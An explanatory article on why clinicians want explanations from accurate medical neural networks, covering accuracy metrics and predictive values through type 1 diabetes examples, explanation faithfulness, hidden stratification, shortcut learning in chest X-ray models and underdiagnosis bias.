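# Explaining Neural Network Diagnoses: Why Doctors Want Reasons from Highly Accurate Models

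## What is a neural network diagnosis, and what would count as a reason for it?

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one set of numbers into another. In medical diagnosis, the input is a photograph, a scan or the values in a patient's record, and the output is a score for how likely a disease is. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the function until its outputs largely agree with the diagnoses that doctors gave to earlier patients, without anyone writing down the rules that connect input to output. The resulting model can be highly accurate, but the doctor who uses it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Researchers call this a black-box model. The difficulty remains even when the developer publishes every number inside the model, so secrecy is not the main cause. In this field, an explanation is information that accompanies a prediction and purports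 to show why the model made it.

Models of this kind are now ordinary products, mostly in imaging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to June 2026. Radiology accounted for 76.2 percent, cardiovascular medicine for 9.5 percent and neurology for 4.5 percent. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. These figures count permissions to sell, and use in clinics may be quite different. A new version of an old product also adds another entry. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and similar equipment, where the AI typically cleans up an image or helps with positioning rather than making a diagnosis. The list does not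 record what type of model a device contains, so the number of neural networks on it is unknown.

Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted by function the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices listed in the US as of January 2026. They classed 57.5 percent as interpreting images or signals, a category that includes image reconstruction, and 28.0 percent as mainly producing a risk score, an alert or a prediction. Family doctors are less likely to encounter these devices, because most AI diagnostic tools for general practice were still in pilots or research projects in early 2026, according to *The role and utility of artificial intelligence and machine learning*.

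### From a patient to a label

A doctor seeing a 38-year-old man with high blood sugar has to decide whether he has type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, or type 2, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. *Deploying machine learning models in clinical settings* (Brusini, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over 40 percent of people who develop type 1 after the age of 30 are first treated for type 2. This mistake delays the right treatment and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

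Brusini and colleagues tested a model that searches medical records for such patients. It uses 347 predictors, including age, body mass index (BMI), insulin prescriptions and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the past two or three months. The model adds up the outputs of many decision trees and is not a neural network, but a neural network could take the same inputs. Suppose a manufacturer sells such a network and gives its accuracy as 98 percent. The product, this figure and the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

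The man's values first go onto a common scale that shows how far each lies from the average patient: −1.2 for age, −1.0 for BMI, +0.9 for HbA1c. The first layer of the network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

One unit, with weights of −0.5, −0.7 and +0.4 and a constant of −0.2, yields 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.36 − 0.2 = 1.46. Other units have different weights and yield different numbers. The second layer takes these numbers as inputs and does the same, and so on through the network. The last unit converts its sum z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a z of 1.6 becomes 0.83. Because this score exceeds the threshold set by the manufacturer, say 0.5, the screen shows the label "probable type 1 diabetes".

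Image networks work the same way on a larger scale. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained one at Google to find diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Its inputs are the pixel intensities in a photograph of the back of the eye. The network combines nearby pixels into local features, and combines those into features of the whole image. It has 22 million adjustable numbers, and the team averaged the outputs of ten such networks.

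Anyone with access could print out all 22 million weights, but a doctor would learn nothing from them, because no single weight has a clinical meaning that they could agree or disagree with. Leaner patients are more likely to have type 1, but in the small example, one unit's weight of −0.7 on BMI does not by itself show that the network uses this fact. BMI also enters through every other unit in the first layer, and some units in the next layer may subtract this unit's output while others add it. Whether a lower BMI raises this man's score depends on all the other weights together and on his other values.

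Training does not supply such meanings. The weights start as random numbers. For each training example, the procedure compares the output with the known answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Gulshan and colleagues gave their network photographs and eye doctors' grades for them, but no definition of any sign of disease. They thought the network had probably learned to detect haemorrhages and other lesions, but wrote that "the exact features being used are still unknown".

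### What an accuracy figure counts

A function with millions of weights can fit chance patterns in its training set, the examples used to adjust those weights, so developers measure its performance on a test set of other patients. Gulshan and colleagues used 128,175 images for development, four fifths of them to adjust the weights and the rest to choose settings such as when to stop training. They then tested the network on separate collections from the United States and France. *Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Type 1 Diabetes* describes a similar check of a model for detecting the disease in children, which was developed on data from 952,402 children in Wales and validated on data from 1,493,328 in England.

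Each test case has one of four outcomes. The table gives the count of each for the 8,788 gradable US images in the retinal study. "Disease" means that a majority of eight ophthalmologists judged the retinopathy or swelling serious enough for referral.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Network flags the image | 617 (true positives) | 150 (false positives) |
| Network clears the image | 66 (false negatives) | 7,955 (true negatives) |

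Accuracy is the share of all cases that the network gets right: (617 + 7,955) / 8,788, or 97.5 percent. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that it flags: 617 / 683, or 90.3 percent. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it clears: 7,955 / 8,105, or 98.1 percent. An accuracy close to 98 percent went together with missing about one diseased image in ten. (The chance that a flagged patient has the disease, the positive predictive value, is a different quantity again and depends on how common the disease is.)

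All these figures change with the threshold. Gulshan and colleagues also tried a lower threshold suited to screening, which raised sensitivity to 97.5 percent and cut specificity to 93.4 percent. On the same images, that means roughly 17 missed cases instead of 66, and roughly 535 false alarms instead of 150. Accuracy falls to about 94 percent, though a screening clinic may well prefer the result. The children's diabetes model has the same trade-off. *Harnessing Machine Learning, a Subset of Artificial Intelligence, for Early Detection* reports that it caught 71.6 percent of cases when set to raise an alert 10 percent of the time, and 59.8 percent when set to raise one 3.1 percent of the time.

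Moving the threshold can therefore change a patient near it from cleared to flagged, even though neither his body nor the network's weights have changed. Part of the reason for any label is a human decision about which mistake is worse, and a manufacturer can state at least that part in plain words.

### Four questions behind one word

A doctor who asks for an explanation of the label "probable type 1 diabetes" could be asking any of four things.

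1. How does the model work in general? The answer describes its inputs, its layers and its training.
2. Why did it give this output for this patient? The answer identifies what in his data drove the score to 0.83.
3. What evidence in the patient supports the diagnosis? The answer concerns his body, and a doctor could give it without any model.
4. How well has the model done in tests? The answer consists of figures like those above, and of the patients and clinics behind them.

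An eye-screening programme in southern India shows how a good answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) followed up a system that grew out of the Google network and had screened more than 600,000 people. Specialists graded the photographs of a random sample of 4,537 patients. Among gradable images, the system's sensitivity for the severe forms of the disease was 97.0 percent and its specificity was 96.4 percent. It graded four severe cases too low, but still high enough for referral. Few medical devices have been checked this way after years of routine use.

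When the system flags a woman's photograph, the percentages are the same for her as for the next patient, so a doctor cannot tell from them what in her photograph produced the score. A description of how the layers combine pixels doesn't help either, because it applies equally to every photograph. An ophthalmologist may find hard exudates, fatty deposits that leak from damaged vessels, close to the centre of her retina. These are evidence of disease and may determine her treatment, but their presence doesn't establish whether the network responded to them or to something else.

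People in the field often want different things from an explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. They describe AI experts as often concerned with transparency and traceability, and clinicians as concerned with decision support and patient safety. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies and found that the field also had several competing definitions of what an evaluation should measure. Calling a product "explainable" therefore means little unless the seller says which question its explanations answer.

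### True reasons and convincing ones

The hard question for a neural network is why it gave a particular output, and there are two broad ways to approach it. One is to build an interpretable model, which a person can follow from input to output without another tool. For example, a clinic might add up points for age under 40, low BMI and an early need for insulin. The doctor can redo the sum by hand, and the sum is the reason for the result. The other way is to keep the black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training, such as a heat map of the image regions that supposedly mattered most.

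A claim that a model is "interpretable" also needs checking. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of attention, a component of language-processing networks that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation, until later work cast doubt on whether the weights showed what drove the output.

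Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with the difference between faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what produced the prediction, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. For example, a second network could be trained on ophthalmologists' sentences and then write a sentence of its own under each flagged photograph. It might write "microaneurysms near the macula" because ophthalmologists often write that about diseased eyes. The sentence could even be true of the eye while the first network's score came from some other feature. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when somebody acts on it believing that it shows the model's reasoning. Their example is a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

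Doctors therefore cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Agreement with medical knowledge does not prove faithfulness either. When a network makes a mistake for a bad reason, a faithful explanation should show that reason and look wrong. A method whose explanations always look sensible, even when the network is wrong, is suspect.

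An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

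Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. It treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass a strict yes-or-no standard, because every explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. That seems the right question for medicine, where a method might do well on sharp photographs and badly on blurred ones.

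### What a doctor's reasons look like

A doctor who diagnoses type 1 diabetes in the man of 38 would point to his weight loss, the ketones in his urine and a blood test that found antibodies against his insulin-producing cells. A colleague can check each of these. A mechanism also connects them. Without insulin the body cannot use its sugar, so it burns fat instead, which produces ketones. The colleague can object that fasting also produces ketones, or ask whether a negative antibody test would have changed the diagnosis. The antibodies are strong evidence that the man has type 1 diabetes, but they cannot be the reason for the network's 0.83 if the network never received the test result.

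Doctors' reasons have weaknesses too. In the retinal study, the ophthalmologists' average agreement on the US images with referable disease was 77.7 percent, and all eight agreed on only 19.6 percent of them. People also explain themselves for purposes other than reporting how they reached a decision, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among these, along with learning, checking, teaching and assigning blame. A doctor may well reach a diagnosis on a hunch and come up with the reasons afterwards, but those reasons still commit the doctor to claims about the patient that someone else can test and find false.

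The doctor can also test the network to a limited extent, by entering a higher BMI for the same man and running the model again. The score might drop to 0.61. The doctor would then know that BMI affected the score in this case, but not why body weight would matter in a disease of the immune system.

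## What does "98 percent accurate" tell a doctor about one patient?

Body weight helps doctors tell the two main kinds of diabetes apart because excess weight is a major cause of type 2, although leanness plays no part in the immune attack behind type 1. A patient with type 1 needs insulin for life. If a doctor misses the disease, the patient goes without insulin, and ketones can build up until they cause ketoacidosis, which can kill. *Predicting type 1 diabetes in children using electronic health records* (Daniel, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that a quarter of UK children with type 1 already have ketoacidosis when they are diagnosed, a share that had not changed in 25 years. The classic signs of type 1 are thirst, tiredness, weight loss and frequent urination, but some children lack them, and a family doctor sees many tired children who have something more common.

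Adults face a different risk, treatment for the wrong type of diabetes. Brusini and colleagues give several reasons. Doctors traditionally associate type 1 with childhood, type 1 can start in adults much as type 2 does, and BMI can be a poor guide to which type an adult has. Many adults with diabetes also see a family doctor but never a specialist.

Two blood tests can usually show whether a patient has type 1 diabetes. One looks for islet autoantibodies, which are markers of the immune attack and can appear years before symptoms. The other measures C-peptide, a fragment that the pancreas releases along with insulin, so a low level means that the patient makes little insulin. McGrail, Sears and colleagues (2026) point out in *Genetic association and machine learning improve the prediction of type 1 diabetes* that autoantibodies can come and go and are less common when the disease starts in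 adulthood. C-peptide can also stay fairly high for some time after diagnosis. Still, because these tests exist, a model's label is mostly useful for deciding whom to test and how urgently.

### From test results to the chance of disease

Suppose that the manufacturer's 98 percent describes both the sensitivity and the specificity of its network. A doctor with a flagged patient needs another number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It follows from counting. Take N people, of whom a share p have type 1. The model correctly flags sensitivity × p × N of them. It also flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × N people who do not have the disease. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

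PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

N drops out of the formula but p stays, so nobody can work out what a flag means from the model's sensitivity and specificity alone. For a patient whom the model clears, the corresponding number is the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cleared people who do not have the disease:

NPV = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

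The table applies both formulas to three groups of patients. The number with type 1 in each group is a round figure chosen for illustration.

| | (a) Screening children | (b) Adults with diabetes | (c) Children with new diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have type 1 | 300 | 100 | 900 |
| Found | 294 | 98 | 882 |
| Missed | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| False alarms | 1,994 | 18 | 2 |
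| Correctly cleared | 97,706 | 882 | 98 |
| PPV | 13% | 84% | 99.8% |
| NPV | 99.99% | 99.8% | 84% |

All three columns show results for the same network. When it flags a child in the screening programme, the child probably does not have type 1, because 2 percent of a very large healthy group is more children than 98 percent of a small sick one. In the third group, negative results are the less reliable ones, since 18 of the 116 children the network clears have type 1.

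A flag multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. An adult in the second group starts with odds of 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 49 to 9, a probability of 84 percent. A child in the screening programme starts with odds of about 1 to 332, and the same flag raises them only to 49 to 332, a probability of 13 percent.

The first of the three groups is close to what a large German programme found. Paediatricians in Bavaria have tested more than 220,000 children for islet autoantibodies, and 0.3 percent had early-stage type 1 diabetes, according to epocrates' *Screening beyond family history* (2026), a summary for clinicians. These children had no symptoms yet, and an estimated 36 percent progress to clinical disease within five years. A model that detects clinical disease would therefore have fewer cases to find. In the English records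 that Daniel and colleagues used, 0.10 percent of children had a reliably dated diagnosis before the age of 15. At that prevalence, the PPV of the 98 percent network falls below 5 percent.

The second group probably has too large a share of type 1 cases, which makes the network's PPV look too high. *Development and validation of algorithms to classify type 1 and 2 diabetes* used the Hong Kong Diabetes Register, which covers children as well as adults. Of the 10,196 people whose data were used to develop its algorithms, 60 had type 1. With so few cases, the network's PPV would be about 22 percent instead of 84. The third group's 90 percent is an assumption, and the actual share would be lower wherever many teenagers have type 2. If 700 of the 1,000 children had type 1, a "no" would be right about 95 percent of the time.

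The 38-year-old man belongs to the second group, but he is lean and fairly young, unlike the average adult with diabetes, so his doctor has good reason to start from higher odds. However, the network has already used his age and BMI. It probably raises more false alarms among lean adults under 40 than among adults in general, so a flag in that group should raise the odds by less than a factor of 49. A doctor who raises the starting odds for leanness and then multiplies by 49 counts the same evidence twice. Evidence that the network never received, such as ketones in his urine, is safer to add. The doctor can read the score of 0.83 on the screen as a probability only if the model is well calibrated.

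### Which errors make up the other 2 percent

Manufacturers may also use "98 percent accurate" literally, to mean the share of all cases that the model gets right. This figure is even less informative when a disease is rare. A program that cleared every child in the screening programme without using any data would be right 99,700 times out of 100,000, making it 99.7 percent accurate, but it would miss all 300 affected children. The network in the table finds 294 of them, yet its accuracy is 98.0 percent, so a buyer who compared the two on accuracy would choose the program over the network.

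Among the 1,000 adults, an accuracy of 98 percent means 20 errors, but it doesn't show how many are missed cases and how many are false alarms. If all 20 were missed cases, the model would have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 100 percent, and a fifth of the people with type 1 would go on receiving the wrong treatment. If all 20 were false alarms, the sensitivity would be 100 percent and the specificity 97.8 percent. A doctor needs both sensitivity and specificity to tell these models apart.

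The difference matters because the two errors do unequal harm. Suppose a missed case is k times as harmful as a false alarm. If a patient's chance of having the disease is q, flagging does less expected harm than clearing when q × k is greater than 1 − q, which means when

q > 1 / (1 + k)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 percent, the same as the invented manufacturer's threshold. If a missed case is 50 times as bad, the cut-off drops to about 2 percent. The children flagged in the screening programme have a 13 percent chance of disease, well above that cut-off, so they are worth testing further. With the same weights, the model that misses 20 adults does 1,000 units of harm, compared with 20 units for the model that raises 20 false alarms.

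The factor of 50 is invented, and the real one depends on what happens next. *Yield of a public health screening of children*, an earlier report on the Bavarian programme, gives some evidence on the value of finding cases early. It followed 280 children with presymptomatic type 1 diabetes. Of these, 54 developed clinical disease, and two of the 54 had ketoacidosis, compared with a quarter of newly diagnosed children in the UK. Medical follow-up is a likely reason, though parents who accept screening may also be quicker to see a doctor.

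A false alarm in general practice may lead only to a fingerprick glucose test. Daniel and colleagues think this test would probably be the right response to an alert, though they want a trial of it. But doctors who receive too many alerts start to ignore them, and the network in the screening example produces almost seven false alarms for each child it finds. Early warnings can also cause distress when they are correct. In the Bavarian programme, mothers of children with presymptomatic disease had a median stress score of 3, against 2 for mothers of children without autoantibodies, though their score fell to 2 after a year. It is not known whether screening all children with genetic or antibody tests would do more good than harm, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Strategies for Earlier Detection of Type 1 Diabetes in Children*.

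For an adult, a false alarm does little harm if the doctor responds by ordering autoantibody and C-peptide tests. It does more harm if the doctor starts insulin based on the label alone, because unneeded insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. For a child with newly diagnosed diabetes, the serious error is a wrong "no". At a negative predictive value (NPV) of 84 percent, 16 percent of "no" results are wrong, which is far too many to justify withholding insulin.

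### How precisely a test can measure 98 percent

An accuracy figure is also an estimate from a limited number of patients. Suppose the manufacturer tested its network on 500 people and it was right about 490. Another 500 people from the same population would have given a slightly different count. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share s in n people, its limits are

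[s + z²/(2n) ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With s = 0.98 and n = 500, the limits are 96.4 and 98.9 percent. (Over many repeated tests, about 95 percent of the intervals made this way would contain the true value.) That looks narrow until one turns it round. The error rate could plausibly be anything from 1.1 to 3.6 percent, and the upper figure means more than three times as many mistakes as the lower.

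Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely because only the people with the disease count towards it. If 50 of the 500 had type 1 and the network found 49, its sensitivity would again be 98 percent, but the interval would run from 89.5 to 99.6 percent, so the network could still be missing one case in ten. The same problem arises in large datasets when the disease is rare. Daniel and colleagues had validation records from almost 1.5 million English children, but only 1,516 of the children counted as cases, so their estimate of 71.6 percent sensitivity has an interval from 68.8 to 74.4.

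These intervals account only for chance variation in which patients were sampled for the test. They apply to future patients only if those patients resemble the tested ones, and errors can be concentrated among types of patients who were rare in the test.

### What type 1 diabetes models have achieved

The invented network, with 98 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, is better than the published models for type 1 diabetes described here. Many studies report their results as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the disease than to a random person without it, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Like sensitivity and specificity, the AUC doesn't account for how common the disease is, so a doctor can't use it alone to work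 out how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease.

*Harnessing Machine Learning, a Subset of Artificial Intelligence, for Early Detection*, a 2025 review in the International Journal of Molecular Sciences, included 10 studies. The highest AUC was 0.993, for a model of male patients in a study of 105 people with type 1 diabetes and 105 without, but it dropped to 0.882 on the study's validation set. In a study of 1,142 Saudi children, the best model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of risk factors turned into a probability, with an accuracy of 77 percent. A neural network with two hidden layers came last with 65 percent. Another model sorted patients into pre-diabetes, type 1 and type 2 with an accuracy of 92.5 percent, but insulin use was among its most influential inputs. Patients on insulin have usually already seen a doctor who prescribed it, so a model with this input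 has an easier task than a doctor at the first visit.

Few of these models have been tested on patients from elsewhere. *Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Type 1 Diabetes*, the 2026 review, found external validation in three of its 14 studies. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, for tasks as different as predicting glucose levels within hours and disease within ten years.

*Complication Risk Classification in Children and Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes* (Fllatah and Banjar, 2026) reports an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, of 0.988 for a model that sorts young people by their risk of complications. The score resembles the manufacturer's figure but has little to do with detecting the disease. The data came from 306 participants in Dhaka, half of whom had type 1 diabetes, and contained no risk levels, so the researchers created them with if-then rules from clinical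 guidelines. The rules used factors such as BMI, hypoglycaemia and years since diagnosis. The model used these factors too, so its high score mostly shows that it recovered the rules.

A model's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its positive results that are correct, depends on how common the disease is in the group tested. McGrail and colleagues trained a model for type 1 diabetes on 199 genetic variants and reached 89 percent sensitivity and 84 percent specificity. About a third of the people in their data had type 1 diabetes, which gives a PPV of 74 percent. Among children with a prevalence of 0.3 percent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV below 2 percent. A version of the model that used only the variants also ranked people less well in an independent US cohort, with an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.923 in the original data. A genetic score could still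 help to choose which children should have antibody tests.

The American Diabetes Association's *Novel Artificial Intelligence Models Detect Type 1 Diabetes Risk Before Clinical Onset* (June 2025) announced two models that use US insurance claims and laboratory results to identify people at risk up to a year before diagnosis. Their sensitivity was about 80 percent for people under 25 and 92 percent for older adults. The announcement gives no specificity, so these figures don't show how likely a flagged patient is to have the disease. If 0.3 percent of those screened had it, a model with 80 percent sensitivity would have a PPV of 11 percent if its specificity were 98 percent, and 2 percent if its specificity were 90 percent.

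In *Predicting Future Type 1 Diabetes Onset Risk*, Hood, Walia and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 2.1 percent for a model built on US claims, or one true case in 47 flagged people, at a sensitivity of 20 percent. At their prevalence of 1 in 200, the model would find 100 future cases among 100,000 people, miss 400 and raise about 4,700 false alarms, yet it would still be about 95 percent accurate. Such a model is no use for diagnosis, but it could make antibody testing more efficient, since testing the people it flags would find one case in 47 instead of one in 200.

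Brusini and colleagues accepted a similar trade-off when they looked for adults whom doctors had wrongly recorded as having type 2 diabetes. They tested their model on records from the Philadelphia region, where 0.56 percent of the cases they examined were later reclassified as type 1. They used a threshold so strict that the model caught only 5 percent of these cases. At that threshold, 25.5 percent of its flags were correct, 46 times the rate from random testing. Retraining on local records raised the share of correct flags to 35.4 percent. A clinic that tested every flagged patient would confirm about one case for every three or four patients tested, but would miss about 95 percent of the misclassified patients.

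The UK work is closest to what happens in a family doctor's surgery. Daniel and colleagues combined several kinds of model and used 26 predictors, including recorded symptoms, prescriptions and the time between visits. At the 10 percent alert rate, the combined model caught 71.6 percent of cases, compared with 65.8 percent for logistic regression. Random alerts would have caught 19.6 percent, which is higher than 10 percent because most children see a doctor more than once. At the 3.1 percent rate, the model caught 59.8 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for a rule that raised an alert whenever the doctor recorded any of the four classic symptoms.

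The study's totals imply roughly 2,600 alerts for each child found at the higher rate and about 950 at the lower one. The model did worst among the children for whom a missed case is most dangerous. At the higher rate, it caught 62.5 percent of cases in children under seven and 53.4 percent of cases in children who had ketoacidosis at diagnosis. It would also have gained little time for most children. Correct alerts came 9.3 days before diagnosis on average, but the median was zero because at least half came on the day of diagnosis. Of the 1,516 children, 144 had no contact with primary care in the 90 days before diagnosis, so an alert during a consultation could not have helped them.

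## Which patients does an accurate model get wrong, and why is that hard to know?

The UK children's model missed a larger share of the children who already had ketoacidosis than of the others, and the errors of the hypothetical 98 percent accurate network could be as uneven. A doctor could treat 2 percent as the known risk for every patient if the errors fell at random. If they cluster in one kind of patient, those patients face a risk far higher than 2 percent, and everyone else a slightly lower one.

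Take 10,000 adults with diabetes, of whom 1,000 have type 1. With a sensitivity of 98 percent, the network misses 20 of them. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 were over 50 and overweight when the disease began, so that on paper they look like people with type 2. The misses could then fall like this:

| People with type 1 | Number | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 and overweight | 40 | 14 | 65% |
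| Everyone else | 960 | 6 | 99.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

The network is 56 times as likely to miss the disease in the small group as in the large one. The miss rate in the small group could be even higher without changing the overall sensitivity of 98 percent. If a network misses a share m of all cases, and a subgroup makes up a share s of the cases, it can miss up to m/s of the subgroup's cases. Here that is 0.02/0.04, or half. If a subgroup makes up 2 percent of the cases or less, the network could miss all of the subgroup's cases and still have a sensitivity of 98 percent.

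A doctor might never notice the missed cases. If 4,000 of the 10,000 adults are over 50 and overweight, then 1 percent of this group has type 1. The network rules out type 1 for about 3,900 of them and is wrong for 14 of those. Because the disease is rare in this group, a "no" is right 99.6 percent of the time even though the network misses a third of the cases.

### Subtypes that nobody labelled

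Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a real network with almost the same headline figure. It detected 98.1 percent of 643 hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist then labelled each fracture by type. The network had detected 90.0 percent of subtle fractures and 91.1 percent of cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 13 percent of the total but, at these rates, about 7 of the 12 misses. The numbers are small, with only 38 fractures counted as subtle, but both differences were statistically significant.

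Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A label such as "fracture" or "lung cancer" covers several conditions that look different, and a model's average performance on the label mostly reflects the common ones. The model is more likely to do badly on a subtype that is rare, has faint signs or is often mislabelled. In one collection of bone X-rays, doctors had marked each image as normal or abnormal, but they marked only 60 percent of those with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A network trained on this collection had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. The researchers think this failure does little harm, since the disease is rarely urgent.

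When a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a well-known type of chest X-ray network, many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80 percent of collapsed lungs had one. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, a gap that was not visible in the overall figure of 0.87. The network did worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

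Finding such subtypes takes a lot of work. Doctors can label them in advance, but only the ones they think of. They can also review the errors, as the radiologist did, and hope to spot a pattern. Software can sort the images into groups by the network's internal values and look for a group with many errors. This worked quite well for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17 percent of the high-error group and 84 percent of the low-error group. On the bone X-rays, the groups hardly differed.

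Work from 2026 still treats this as unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to clinicians don't always match the categories developers have recorded. Developers usually check a model's performance by age, sex or hospital, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such checks cannot detect failures tied to image properties that nobody recorded. Sorting images by the network's internal values may not reveal these failures either, because training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so images that differ in these properties can end up in the same group.

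An explanation would help doctors catch some of these errors. A heat map that lit up over the chest drain would have warned a doctor straight away. A heat map is less useful for a missed hairline fracture, because the network has responded to nothing in particular and there is little to highlight. Doctors also can't learn from the explanation of one image that the network misses one in ten fractures of that kind.

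### Shortcuts

The chest drain is a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Shortcuts can be much harder to see than a chest drain. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a network on images from two of them, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two systems but 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

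Doctors at Mount Sinai had X-rayed mostly inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and 34.2 percent of the images there were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2 percent at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. The pneumonia network could have relied on the hospital in this way, since a similar network identified it correctly in more than 99.9 percent of cases. Within each hospital, where this information couldn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

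To test the idea directly, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed. With 5 percent at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on the home hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 at home and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut made the network look better in the developer's own test and made it worse everywhere else. (Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern held in all four unbalanced sets.)

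Developers could go wrong even more easily with COVID-19, because early in the pandemic several groups took X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this method with 408 COVID images, mostly from figures in publications, and 112,120 non-COVID images from a single US hospital. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler models lost as much, and stricter labels didn't close the gap.

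Explanations were useful here because heat maps repeatedly highlighted the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, which looked different in the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these markers between images. The predicted odds of COVID changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, confirming that the model relied on the markers.

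Heat maps work less well when the shortcut isn't confined to one part of the image. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. The identifying traces may come from the scanner or from the way a hospital compresses its files. A heat map could then highlight the lungs, where a doctor would hope to see it, even though the network was responding to the hospital's image processing.

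Testing at another hospital isn't a complete safeguard either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections of images. If either is correlated with COVID in both collections, a model can score well on the outside test by using that shortcut instead of signs of disease.

### Patients whom a model clears too often

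Errors can also be more common in patient groups that hospitals do record. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three large US collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They measured how often each network labeled a sick patient "no finding". In the one collection that recorded race and insurance, this happened more often to women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. The NIH collection was an exception, with the highest rates among men and people over 80, although the figure for the over-80s is based on very few images.

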